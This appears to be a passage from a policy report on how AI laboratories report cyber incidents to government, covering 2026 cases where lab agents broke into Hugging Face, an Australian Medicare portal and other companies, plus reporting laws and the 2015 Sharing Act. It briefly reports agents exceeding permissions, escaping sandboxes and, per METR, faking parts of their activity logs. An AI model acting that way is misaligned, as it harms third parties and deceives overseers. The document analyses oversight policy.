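The most serious objection to relying on industry exchanges is that they serve their members. Joining Akrites takes money or engineers, and a rural water utility usually has neither to spare. It also has no findings of its own to bring to Athena. Meserole told Congress that advanced AI makes such operators more attractive targets. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward was too small for the effort, but automation reduces the effort.

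During Athena's 30 days, members, which are the best-defended companies in the country, can run the repaired library, while a hospital that does not belong keeps running the flawed one without knowing that a repair exists. There is a good reason to withhold the information, since a maintainer may need the time and telling every hospital would amount to telling the public.

Chainguard's answer for small operators is for Athena's partners to block attacks in the network. A regional hospital with one IT worker can then benefit without doing anything, or even knowing about the flaw. This is probably the most useful idea in any of the private programs, but it works only where the hospital's traffic passes through a partner's equipment and the partner can recognise the attack. It may not protect a pump controller on a utility's internal network from an intruder who reaches it with a stolen password.

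Existing exchanges can also reach some small public bodies. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a trial with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), through which state and local governments share threat information. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find flaws in their systems and decide which risks to reduce first. They will still have to fix the flaws themselves. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, and federal support for MS-ISAC has changed, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

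Akrites lacks the government's secret intelligence about foreign states' plans, as supporters of a federal clearinghouse also point out, but that does not mean the government has to run the clearinghouse. An official at CISA or the NSA could ask Akrites to repair a particular library first without explaining why, because the engineers do not need to know the source.

To do so, the official would have to know that the library had an unrepaired flaw, and none of the three industry programs has published a procedure for telling the government. Akrites could provide one with little effort. It has already promised to coordinate with government, so it could choose a single office, most naturally at CISA, and send it the name of each affected component when the embargo begins. The office would reply with any change in priority. It would not need the details of the flaw, so a leak would do less harm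 than if a full report leaked, although attackers could still learn where to look from a component's name.

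## Whether voluntary sharing is fast enough without a legal duty to report

Gold Eagle, CAISI's agreements and the industry exchanges all let laboratories decide whether and when to report. In 2026 several laboratories learned that their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests or training. The time they took to tell anyone is a fair test of voluntary reporting.

### Four cases from 2026

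| Case | Event | Laboratory knew | Government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July from Hugging Face; date of OpenAI's own notice unknown | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown, but by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | By late July | Date unknown | 18 September |
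| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without outside warning. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026) but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI connected its model to the attack only on 20 July, after contacting Hugging Face again about stolen credentials, and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face later dated the start of the hacking to 9 July (Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*).

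It is unclear when OpenAI first told the US government. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* shows that Michael Kratsios had received a briefing by 23 July. According to Business Standard's *Trump admin monitors OpenAI incident as lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch'*, the briefing was "on the disclosure", so it may have come after the public announcement.

Google's Gemini breached three companies during a test run by Irregular, an Israeli security firm that also worked for other laboratories. Irregular told all the affected laboratories in late July (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Google said it had informed the three companies (Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*) and notified authorities (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by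 cybersecurity firm*), but neither report gives a date. The public learned of the breaches in September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal story. Google had seen no need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended.

The breaches by Anthropic's models dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). ETV Bharat also links them to Irregular's tests. If Anthropic learned of the breaches from Irregular in late July, it disclosed them publicly within days. It does not appear to have said publicly whether or when it told a government agency.

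In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

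### Delay in detecting and delay in telling

A channel from laboratories to government can shorten only the time a laboratory takes to report an incident after recording it. In the Medicare case, up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 passed before it told Australia. If OpenAI had reported the incident through a continuous channel three days after recording it, the total would have been about 58 days.

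OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it reviewed its models' earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It then chose to wait until its investigation was complete so that it could give the Australian agencies a detailed account. The company has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). A standing agreement to send incomplete findings might have changed that choice.

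The Hugging Face delay was mostly in detection. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation. On Willison's timeline, nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI understood what had happened, although the headline suggests that the company was withholding the news. OpenAI might have understood sooner, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reported that researchers had traced warning signs to two months before the attack, and that OpenAI accepted that some early signs should have triggered a faster response. In Google's case, detection took roughly two to three months, unless the company knew before Irregular told it.

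A channel that also carries victims' reports to laboratories could speed up detection. By 16 July Hugging Face had extracted technical traces of the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. If a federal agency had sent those traces to every large laboratory and asked each to search its own records, OpenAI might have recognised its agents several days earlier. Hugging Face did publish a notice, but OpenAI took four more days to make the connection after it appeared.

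The affected Australian agency had not noticed the intrusion, and Albanese wanted to know why. A channel from laboratories is most valuable in cases like this, where the government depends on the laboratory to learn of an incident. But the agency was slow to act on OpenAI's email, which had gone to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived, began to validate the flaw after the weekend, and took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email. That afternoon they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it. The affected agency's security chief explained that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the intrusion. A US agency in the same position would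 probably do the same, so CAISI could easily be the last to hear about an incident reported to CISA.

Even one company reported flaws at very different speeds. OpenAI traced the July attack to a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product, on 19 July and had told the product's maker by 21 July. It took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a flaw in its portal. OpenAI made the first report during a crisis, when a victim was already asking questions in public, but nobody outside the company was waiting for the second.

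These four cases probably make voluntary reporting look better than it is, because they include only incidents that eventually became public, in Google's case through a newspaper.

### Which legal duties reach a laboratory

| Duty | Status | Deadline | Recipient | If a laboratory's agent enters someone else's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal critical-infrastructure rule | At the White House since 1 October 2026 | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | The victim probably reports; the laboratory's duty is doubtful |
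| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services | The laboratory reports only if the incident meets a high threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State | Depends on how the state reads "critical safety incident" |

The federal rule would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). According to MeriTalk (2026), CISA missed its September target and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and the rule was still pending there on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. In 16 critical sectors, the draft applies to organisations too large to count as small businesses and to some smaller ones. Information technology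 is one of the sectors, so the rule would very probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, unless CISA narrows the definition.

However, a company has to report only substantial incidents that it experiences itself. After an attack like the one in July, that duty would most naturally fall on Hugging Face, if it is large enough. OpenAI might have had to report too, because its agents also exceeded their permissions inside its own research network, but its lawyers could argue that Congress did not intend to cover a test that went wrong on a company's own machines. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital, the hospital would report the break-in, but the laboratory would have no obvious duty to share what it knew about the attackers. The rule does not cover jailbreaks or unexploited software flaws.

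SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to any AI developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the incidents that developers must report: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls.

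The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The deception category looks closer to applying, because an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident.

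Even when an incident qualifies under SB 53, federal defenders may not learn of it quickly. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with the federal government but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The provisions visible in that copy set no deadline for sharing it.

According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A continuous channel would replace this kind of periodic reporting.

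The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. For a company with revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, concludes that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents.

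According to the same report, SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline than California's 15 days, but if New York interprets "critical safety incident" as narrowly as California does, a repeat of the July attack would not have to be reported there either. The act was not in force during any of the four cases.

Some laboratories have other reporting duties. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about serious cyber incidents within four days, and cleared defense contractors must report to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The duty to tell investors applies to Google's parent company, Alphabet, but three brief intrusions into other companies' systems would hardly matter to its investors.

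### What a deadline would change

According to Hunton, CISA is supposed to use companies' reports under the 2022 Act to help victims, find trends across sectors and warn others. It can do this much better if every company reports, not just the willing ones. A deadline also limits how long a company can spend perfecting its account. If a 72-hour deadline had run from 12 August for the Medicare intrusion, Australia would have been told by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it was. Even California's 15-day deadline would have meant telling Australia two weeks earlier.

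A legal duty also takes some decisions away from the company. Google may have been right that its incidents did not warrant a public announcement, but a government agency might have wanted to compare them with Anthropic's and ask whether other customers of Irregular had the same problem. Two members of Congress have proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model that its developer has lost control of, but the department could use that power only if it learned of the incident in time.

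The main argument against deadlines is that they involve lawyers in reporting. Mondaq advises companies to involve counsel in assessing each incident, as part of a privileged internal investigation, and its *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) suggests holding even rehearsals under outside counsel. This advice is sensible for companies, but it means a lawyer may read an engineer's finding before any agency does, and may cut whatever is uncertain.

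A legal duty to report could discourage informal calls most. The federal 72-hour reporting period starts when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred. If an engineer phones CISA on Monday about some odd log entries, the agency could later cite the call as proof that the period began then. A cautious lawyer would tell the engineer not to phone until the facts were clear. The same caution could end the informal briefings that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

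The Medicare case weakens this plausible objection by showing that voluntary reporting can also produce the late, polished reports that critics expect from a mandate. OpenAI had no apparent deadline, yet it held back its findings until it could present a full account. It eventually sent a five-paragraph email, most of which it could presumably have sent in August.

Earlier mandates offer little evidence either way. About 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors already have to report cyber incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), but neither that article nor Mondaq's advice gives figures on how quickly the reports arrive or what officials do with them. Mondaq writes that reporting duties work best when companies build them into their procedures in advance, which is a lawyer's judgement rather than a measured result.

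A federal mandate can be slow to take effect. Congress passed the existing reporting law in March 2022, and companies still had no duty to report under it in December 2026. If a new federal law on AI agents passed in January 2027 and took as long, the first report would come no earlier than late 2031. CAISI could add a notification term to its agreements much sooner, though a developer could refuse it.

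SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, but on the state's reading it did not require a report of the year's best-known agent incident. A reporting deadline helps only if the law's definition of an incident covers what happens. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI itself wanted a stronger law.

The best case is for a narrow duty with two stages. A laboratory that has good reason to believe its agent entered an outside system without permission would have 72 hours to tell CISA which system the agent entered, when, and whether it still had access. The laboratory could send the explanation later, much as the draft federal rule provides for supplementary reports. An early phone call should count as the first notice rather than start the 72-hour period. Jailbreaks and unexploited software flaws are better left to voluntary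 channels for now, because laboratories and agencies do not yet agree on which ones are serious.

One report should also serve several agencies. Emil Sayegh, head of the compliance firm CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that the last thing a company needs during an incident is to send several forms to different entities. The draft federal rule already exempts some companies that report to another agency if CISA has a sharing agreement with that agency. California can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If officials used both provisions, a laboratory could report once, and the agencies would have to pass the report on.

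None of this would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's own proposal for SB 53 comes closer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, which should help developers find such conduct sooner.

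Monitoring also depends on keeping records. Zack Finstad of the technology firm Logically told Infosecurity Magazine that some organisations keep only 30 days of data and may discover an incident after 60 days. In August, OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare intrusion because it still had its records from June. The draft federal rule would make companies keep evidence for two years, but only for incidents they have reported, so it would not cover the logs of an intrusion nobody has noticed yet.

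## Whether the law protects a company that shares

Before a laboratory's lawyers approve a report to the government, they will want to know who could use it against the company. A customer might sue over data in the report, a competitor might allege collusion, a journalist might request the report under a public-records law, or a regulator might open a case. The main federal protection against these risks is the 2015 Sharing Act, which Congress passed because such worries had kept companies from sharing information. According to *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, an information-sharing body for financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU virus in May 2000, hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the agencies concerned. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected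 devices.

### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

The Act protects only two categories of information. One is the cyber threat indicator, which is information "necessary to describe or identify" an item on a list in section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. The list includes security vulnerabilities, ways to exploit them or defeat a security control, malicious reconnaissance, attackers' remote control of systems they have broken into, and the harm an incident has caused or could cause. It also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it.

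The other category is defensive measures, which are anything applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability. Patches and rules that block an attacker's server qualify, but tools that break into or seriously damage someone else's system do not.

DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) lists further conditions. A company that shares an indicator must:

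- do so to protect an information system, or the information in it, from a threat or vulnerability;
- remove any information that it knows to be personal and that is not directly related to the threat;
- guard the material against unauthorised access;
- respect any lawful limits set by whoever supplied the information.

The two departments warn that, because of the word "necessary", the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive or bulk network logs may fall outside the Act, although indicators extracted from them would qualify. A laboratory that catches a criminal using its model should therefore send the attacker's server addresses, malicious code and relevant prompts, and leave out the rest of the account's history.

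### A software flaw, a jailbreak and a test score

Suppose that in one week a laboratory finds a flaw in an operating system, discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to write attack code, and sees a new model score far higher than its predecessor on hacking exercises.

| Finding | Does the Act cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in an operating system | Clearly | Security vulnerabilities are on the statutory list |
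| Jailbreak that produces attack code | Arguably | It defeats a control in software, but perhaps not one that protects a computer system |
| Score showing new hacking skill | Probably not | It identifies neither a flaw nor an attack |

The operating-system flaw is an easy case, since DHS and DOJ give the example of a software publisher that shares a vulnerability in its own product. A working demonstration of the attack also counts, because it is a method of exploiting the flaw.

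The laboratory's best argument that the Act covers the jailbreak is that the Act defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of software, hardware or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A model is software, and the prompt defeats a control. The flaw need not have harmed anyone yet. But the Act also requires that the laboratory share the jailbreak for the purpose of protecting an information system. That purpose is obvious if the prompt makes an AI agent hand over its user's files, and plausible if the prompt produces attack code that criminals could use on other people's systems. The Act fits badly if the prompt produces instructions for a biological weapon, because the danger is then to people.

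Another difficulty is that the definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes any action that solely violates a consumer's terms of service. A user who gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer may have done only that. The definition of a vulnerability has no such exclusion, so the laboratory could still rely on it, though without official support. According to CNAS, the Department of Homeland Security's November 2025 guidance does not mention AI.

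Distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, raises the same problem. CNAS wants Congress to protect the sharing of warning signs such as unusual query patterns, which companies might otherwise see as evidence only of a breach of terms.

The test score has the weakest claim to protection. Under the Act a threat is an action, and a score measures what a model could do if someone used it for an attack. Companies may share malware even if it has never run, but malware is itself a means of attack. A general-purpose model has many other uses, so comparing it to malware may not help the laboratory. Parts of the evaluation could still qualify. If the model found an unknown flaw in a real product during the test, the laboratory could report that flaw under the Act and rely on its agreement with CAISI to keep the score confidential.

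Evidence of misuse is usually easier to classify. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. The group's methods and control servers would be cyber threat indicators, and the names of its victims would be too in some circumstances.

Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The office added that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the Act predates generative AI.

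### What each protection covers

| Protection | When it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from lawsuits over sharing | A private company shares with another company or the government | Reports to the federal government must take certain routes |
| Antitrust exemption | Private companies share with or help each other | It does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts |
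| Exemption from public-records laws | A company shares with the government | It covers only indicators and defensive measures |
| Limit on regulatory use | A company shares with the government | Agencies may use the information to develop cybersecurity rules |

Section 1505, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), requires courts to promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. This immunity does not cover the problem the company reports. If a laboratory tells CISA that a flaw in its chatbot exposed customers' files, the customers can still sue over the exposure, though not over the report.

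The antitrust exemption in section 1503 of the U.S. Code matters for exchanges such as the Frontier Model Forum's. It allows Anthropic and OpenAI to compare software flaws, but it would not cover a discussion of launch dates on the same call, because the Act excludes information about future competitive planning. The exemption covers the jailbreaks that Forum members exchange only if they are cyber threat indicators, and it probably does not cover the "capabilities of concern". Even without the exemption, the practical risk may be small. In 2014, before the Act existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

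Federal agencies must withhold protected information from Freedom of Information Act requesters, and state public-records laws cannot force its release. Reporting an indicator to the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection or attorney-client privilege, so a laboratory can report a flaw during an internal investigation without giving up the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.

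Sharing under the Act does not satisfy a legal duty to report. A company that sends CISA an indicator must still report the incident if another law requires it.

### Why a report sent only to CAISI has less protection

A company that reports to the federal government generally gets immunity only if it sends the report through the Department of Homeland Security. It can do this through Automated Indicator Sharing, an email to CISA, or a form on CISA's website. DHS and DOJ explain that a report sent to another federal agency does not get immunity, even if that agency immediately forwards it to Homeland Security.

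CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so a company that sent a report only to CAISI would not have immunity. If the report contained a cyber threat indicator, it would still be exempt from public-records requests, and the limit on regulatory use would still apply. The same is true of a report sent only to the NSA or the FBI.

Companies that share information with each other do not have to involve Homeland Security to get immunity, but they must meet the Act's other conditions. As a result, a laboratory that reports a software flaw to a competitor has more protection from lawsuits than one that reports it to CAISI.

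Section 1504 of the U.S. Code has two exceptions to the rule about routes:

1. A company may talk to another federal agency about an indicator it has already shared, to describe the threat or develop a defense.
2. A regulated company may tell its own federal regulator about a threat.

The second exception will not help laboratories because CAISI does not regulate them, but the first is very useful. A laboratory that reports a flaw to CISA by email can discuss it with CAISI ten minutes later and have immunity for both communications, provided the discussion stays within the Act. If it tells CAISI first, it has no immunity for that first report. A laboratory could make the email to CISA a standard step before contacting any other agency, which would take almost no effort.

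Phone calls need similar care, because the guidance does not list them among the ways to share information through the Homeland Security process. An engineer with urgent news about a flaw could send CISA a two-line email before phoning, so that the call counts as a discussion of an indicator already shared.

Neither the Act nor the guidance mentions VINCE. A report through it is probably protected, since it either reaches CISA through an online form or goes to Carnegie Mellon, a private university. Gold Eagle involves three departments, so protection there also depends on the route. An indicator submitted through CISA's system has a better claim to immunity than one emailed to a Treasury official.

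The President could give the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, a protected channel for receiving indicators. To designate an additional agency, he must give Congress at least 30 days' notice and certify that the designation is necessary. Commerce and the Treasury are among the seven "appropriate Federal entities" listed in section 1501 of the U.S. Code, so either could qualify. The Act does not let him designate the Defense Department, including the NSA. Congress would have to amend the law to give laboratories full protection when they report a new flaw directly to the agency that runs the classified tests.

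The Act, unlike Executive Order 14409, also requires federal procedures to ensure that an indicator received outside the Homeland Security process reaches all seven entities "as quickly as operationally practicable". If a laboratory reports a software flaw to CAISI, CAISI should therefore pass it on to Homeland Security without unnecessary delay. This duty does not cover test scores that fall outside the Act.

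### Regulators, plaintiffs and prosecutors

Two days after Gold Eagle's launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. The Act reduces both risks, but the warning is still reasonable.

Section 1504 bars regulators from using a shared indicator against a company's "lawful activities". If a bank reports a flaw it left unrepaired for a year, in breach of a rule requiring prompt repair, an examiner could argue that the neglect was unlawful and the bar does not apply. DHS and DOJ read the bar more broadly, as a prohibition on using shared information in enforcement actions, but their guidance lacks the force of law. The examiner might also find the same flaw during an ordinary inspection.

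A plaintiff who never sees the report could still sue over the flaw and ask the bank for its own records. The privilege rule would protect the lawyers' advice in those records, but not necessarily the underlying facts.

Prosecutors are a greater concern for a laboratory whose agent has broken into another company's system. The Act lets the government use indicators to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including those under section 1030 of the federal criminal code, the main anti-hacking statute. An accidental intrusion may well not be a crime, but the laboratory cannot count on the Act to keep its report from the Justice Department.

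Lawyers at Wiley Rein recommend that companies rely first on the Act. If it expires, or a company is unsure that it applies, they suggest looking for protection in the contract terms for taking part in Gold Eagle or in administration policy. Such terms could limit which officials may read a bank's reports and bar them from passing the reports to bank examiners. This would help with regulators, but a contract binds only its parties, so it could not make a court dismiss a customer's suit or exempt a document from the Freedom of Information Act.

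Operators that receive a fix through Gold Eagle have a separate problem, because section 1505 gives immunity only for monitoring systems and for sharing or receiving information. The Wiley Rein lawyers also list the use of defensive measures as protected from liability, but section 1505 does not cover it. Section 1503 authorizes a company to use a defensive measure on its own systems despite any conflicting law. That should help a hospital that installs a patch, but it does not require a court to dismiss a suit if the patch breaks a medical device.

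### The advisory council and its replacement

Some useful conversations involve no indicators. For example, the heads of several hospital chains might want to tell officials which of their systems could not survive an attack by a new model. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave them a forum for this until the Department of Homeland Security dismantled it. The department replaced it 15 months later with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*, the new body is meant to expand information-sharing and strengthen cooperation between government and industry.

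Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the filing that established ANCHOR-CI, the replacement for CIPAC, omits the liability protections CIPAC gave participants. Those protections let executives discuss incidents in a group without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, objected that the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

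The 2015 Sharing Act fills only part of this gap. A software flaw that a laboratory presented at an ANCHOR-CI meeting would still be a cyber threat indicator, and the laboratory could secure immunity by emailing it to CISA beforehand. The Act would probably not protect a discussion of the laboratory's latest test scores or of which industries were least prepared for the new model. Senior executives and officials would find that discussion particularly useful because it could help them decide what to protect before an attack.

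### Two lapses and another deadline

The Act has lapsed twice since its original expiry date, 30 September 2025. According to Bureaucracy Times, which cites CISA's guidance, the first lapse ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, during a government shutdown, and the second from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September and later to 11 December. Hunton notes that the February extension changed only the expiry date, so it did not settle how the Act applies to AI.

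Two things limit the effect of a lapse. Section 1510 of the U.S. Code preserves protection for sharing that took place before the Act expired. If the Act expires on 11 December, a report sent on 10 December would stay protected, but one sent on 12 December would not be protected. Congress can also restore protection retroactively. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Wiley Rein, 2026) describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry date. Companies that shared during the lapses therefore seem to be protected, although they could not have known at the time that they would be.

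The evidence so far does not support the steep drop in sharing that supporters of renewal predicted. A CNAS article quotes an unnamed legislative staffer's estimate that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80% to 90%. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the first lapse appeared to have had a limited effect on sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an intelligence-sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen much change without a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times. His account is somewhat more credible because he co-wrote the CNAS article and had warned in it that sharing would fall sharply without the Act.

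None of these accounts gives the number of indicators shared before, during and after a lapse. CISA could provide these figures from Automated Indicator Sharing but does not appear to have done so. Any fall in sharing in October 2025 would be hard to interpret because the shutdown disrupted agencies at the same time. Companies with established contracts and contacts may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to act. A laboratory setting up a new channel has no established arrangements to continue, and its lawyers may be more reluctant to approve one under a law that expires in a few weeks.

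The best chance of a long renewal is section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill. MeriTalk reports that the section would extend the Act through 2035, add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the procedures and guidance for sharing, and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. It would also require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time and to give technical help to organisations that use them.

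The requirement to share in real time would change less than it seems, because section 1502 of the U.S. Code already requires the government's procedures to ensure that it "has and maintains" the capability to do so. Both provisions concern information that the government sends out. Laboratories would gain more from clearer rules on what they may send to the government. A definition of AI will not provide those rules unless Congress or Homeland Security also says whether jailbreaks and test scores count as cyber threat indicators.

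The House passed the defense bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, for reasons unrelated to information-sharing. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep section 1706. Congress did not appear to have passed a long-term renewal by early December, when the more immediate prospect was another stopgap into late March.

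Short extensions pass much more easily because they are included in bills that fund the whole government. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* reported that the Senate approved the bill containing the latest extension by 90 votes to 6.

### Privacy and free speech

When Congress passed the Act, critics worried about how broad a range of information companies could give the government, and there is some basis for this in the text. The Act lets a company share an indicator despite any other law, and DHS and DOJ interpret this as overriding conflicting state privacy laws. A company may include personal information that is directly related to the threat, and it has to remove unrelated information only if it knows the information is personal. Officials may use what they receive to respond to threats of death or serious economic harm, and to investigate crimes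 such as identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

CNAS replies that a decade of practice has done much to resolve these concerns. The Act also limits sharing to information needed to describe a threat, and officials must review the government's privacy guidelines at least every two years.

This reply is more convincing for ordinary threat data than for data from AI laboratories. Much of what companies have shared in the past ten years consists of server addresses and identifiers of malicious files. A laboratory's evidence of misuse would include what people typed into a chatbot. DHS and DOJ already advise particular care with messages written by users, which are more likely to contain sensitive information. If a laboratory mistook a security student for a criminal, it could send the student's conversations to several departments. Updated guidance could reduce this risk by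 having laboratories send only the prompts that show the attack and replace the user's name with a code until an agency needs the name to pursue a suspect.

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has a different objection. He insists that any long-term renewal include a free speech provision. According to Bureaucracy Times, he wants to bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict what people say. Federal News Network calls him a roadblock to an otherwise bipartisan effort.

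The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes actions protected by the First Amendment, so it does not treat lawful speech as a reportable threat. This exclusion does not fully resolve Paul's concern, because officials could pressure a platform without receiving any indicators, but it does mean that Congress could address his concern in a separate law. Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have proposed a ten-year extension with no other changes.

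Paul has also sought to remove the Act's liability protection, according to CNAS, which considers that protection central to the law's success. Removing it would affect laboratories much more than a speech provision would. The information they share would still be exempt from public-records laws, but a customer could sue them for sharing it, even if CISA had used it to warn the next victim.

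## Whether faster reports lead to faster repairs

Even if the law protected every report, a laboratory that reported a flaw sooner would not necessarily get it repaired sooner. Katie Moussouris raised this objection to Gold Eagle in Luta Security's post on the launch, writing, "Bug identification was never the bottleneck. Process is." Her main evidence was Anthropic's count of the flaws its models had found in open-source software. Of the nearly 1,600 flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had patched 97, or about 6%.

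Moussouris's firm sells advice on handling such reports, but Anthropic, which sells the models that find the flaws, largely agrees with her. In May Anthropic wrote that finding flaws had become so easy that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

### Anthropic's figures

Moussouris cited the 97 patches in July, but the number dates from 22 May. Coopersmith (2026) recorded it on a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November. The table compares the figures for 22 May and 2 November. The May number of confirmed flaws comes from The Next Web.

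| Running total | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
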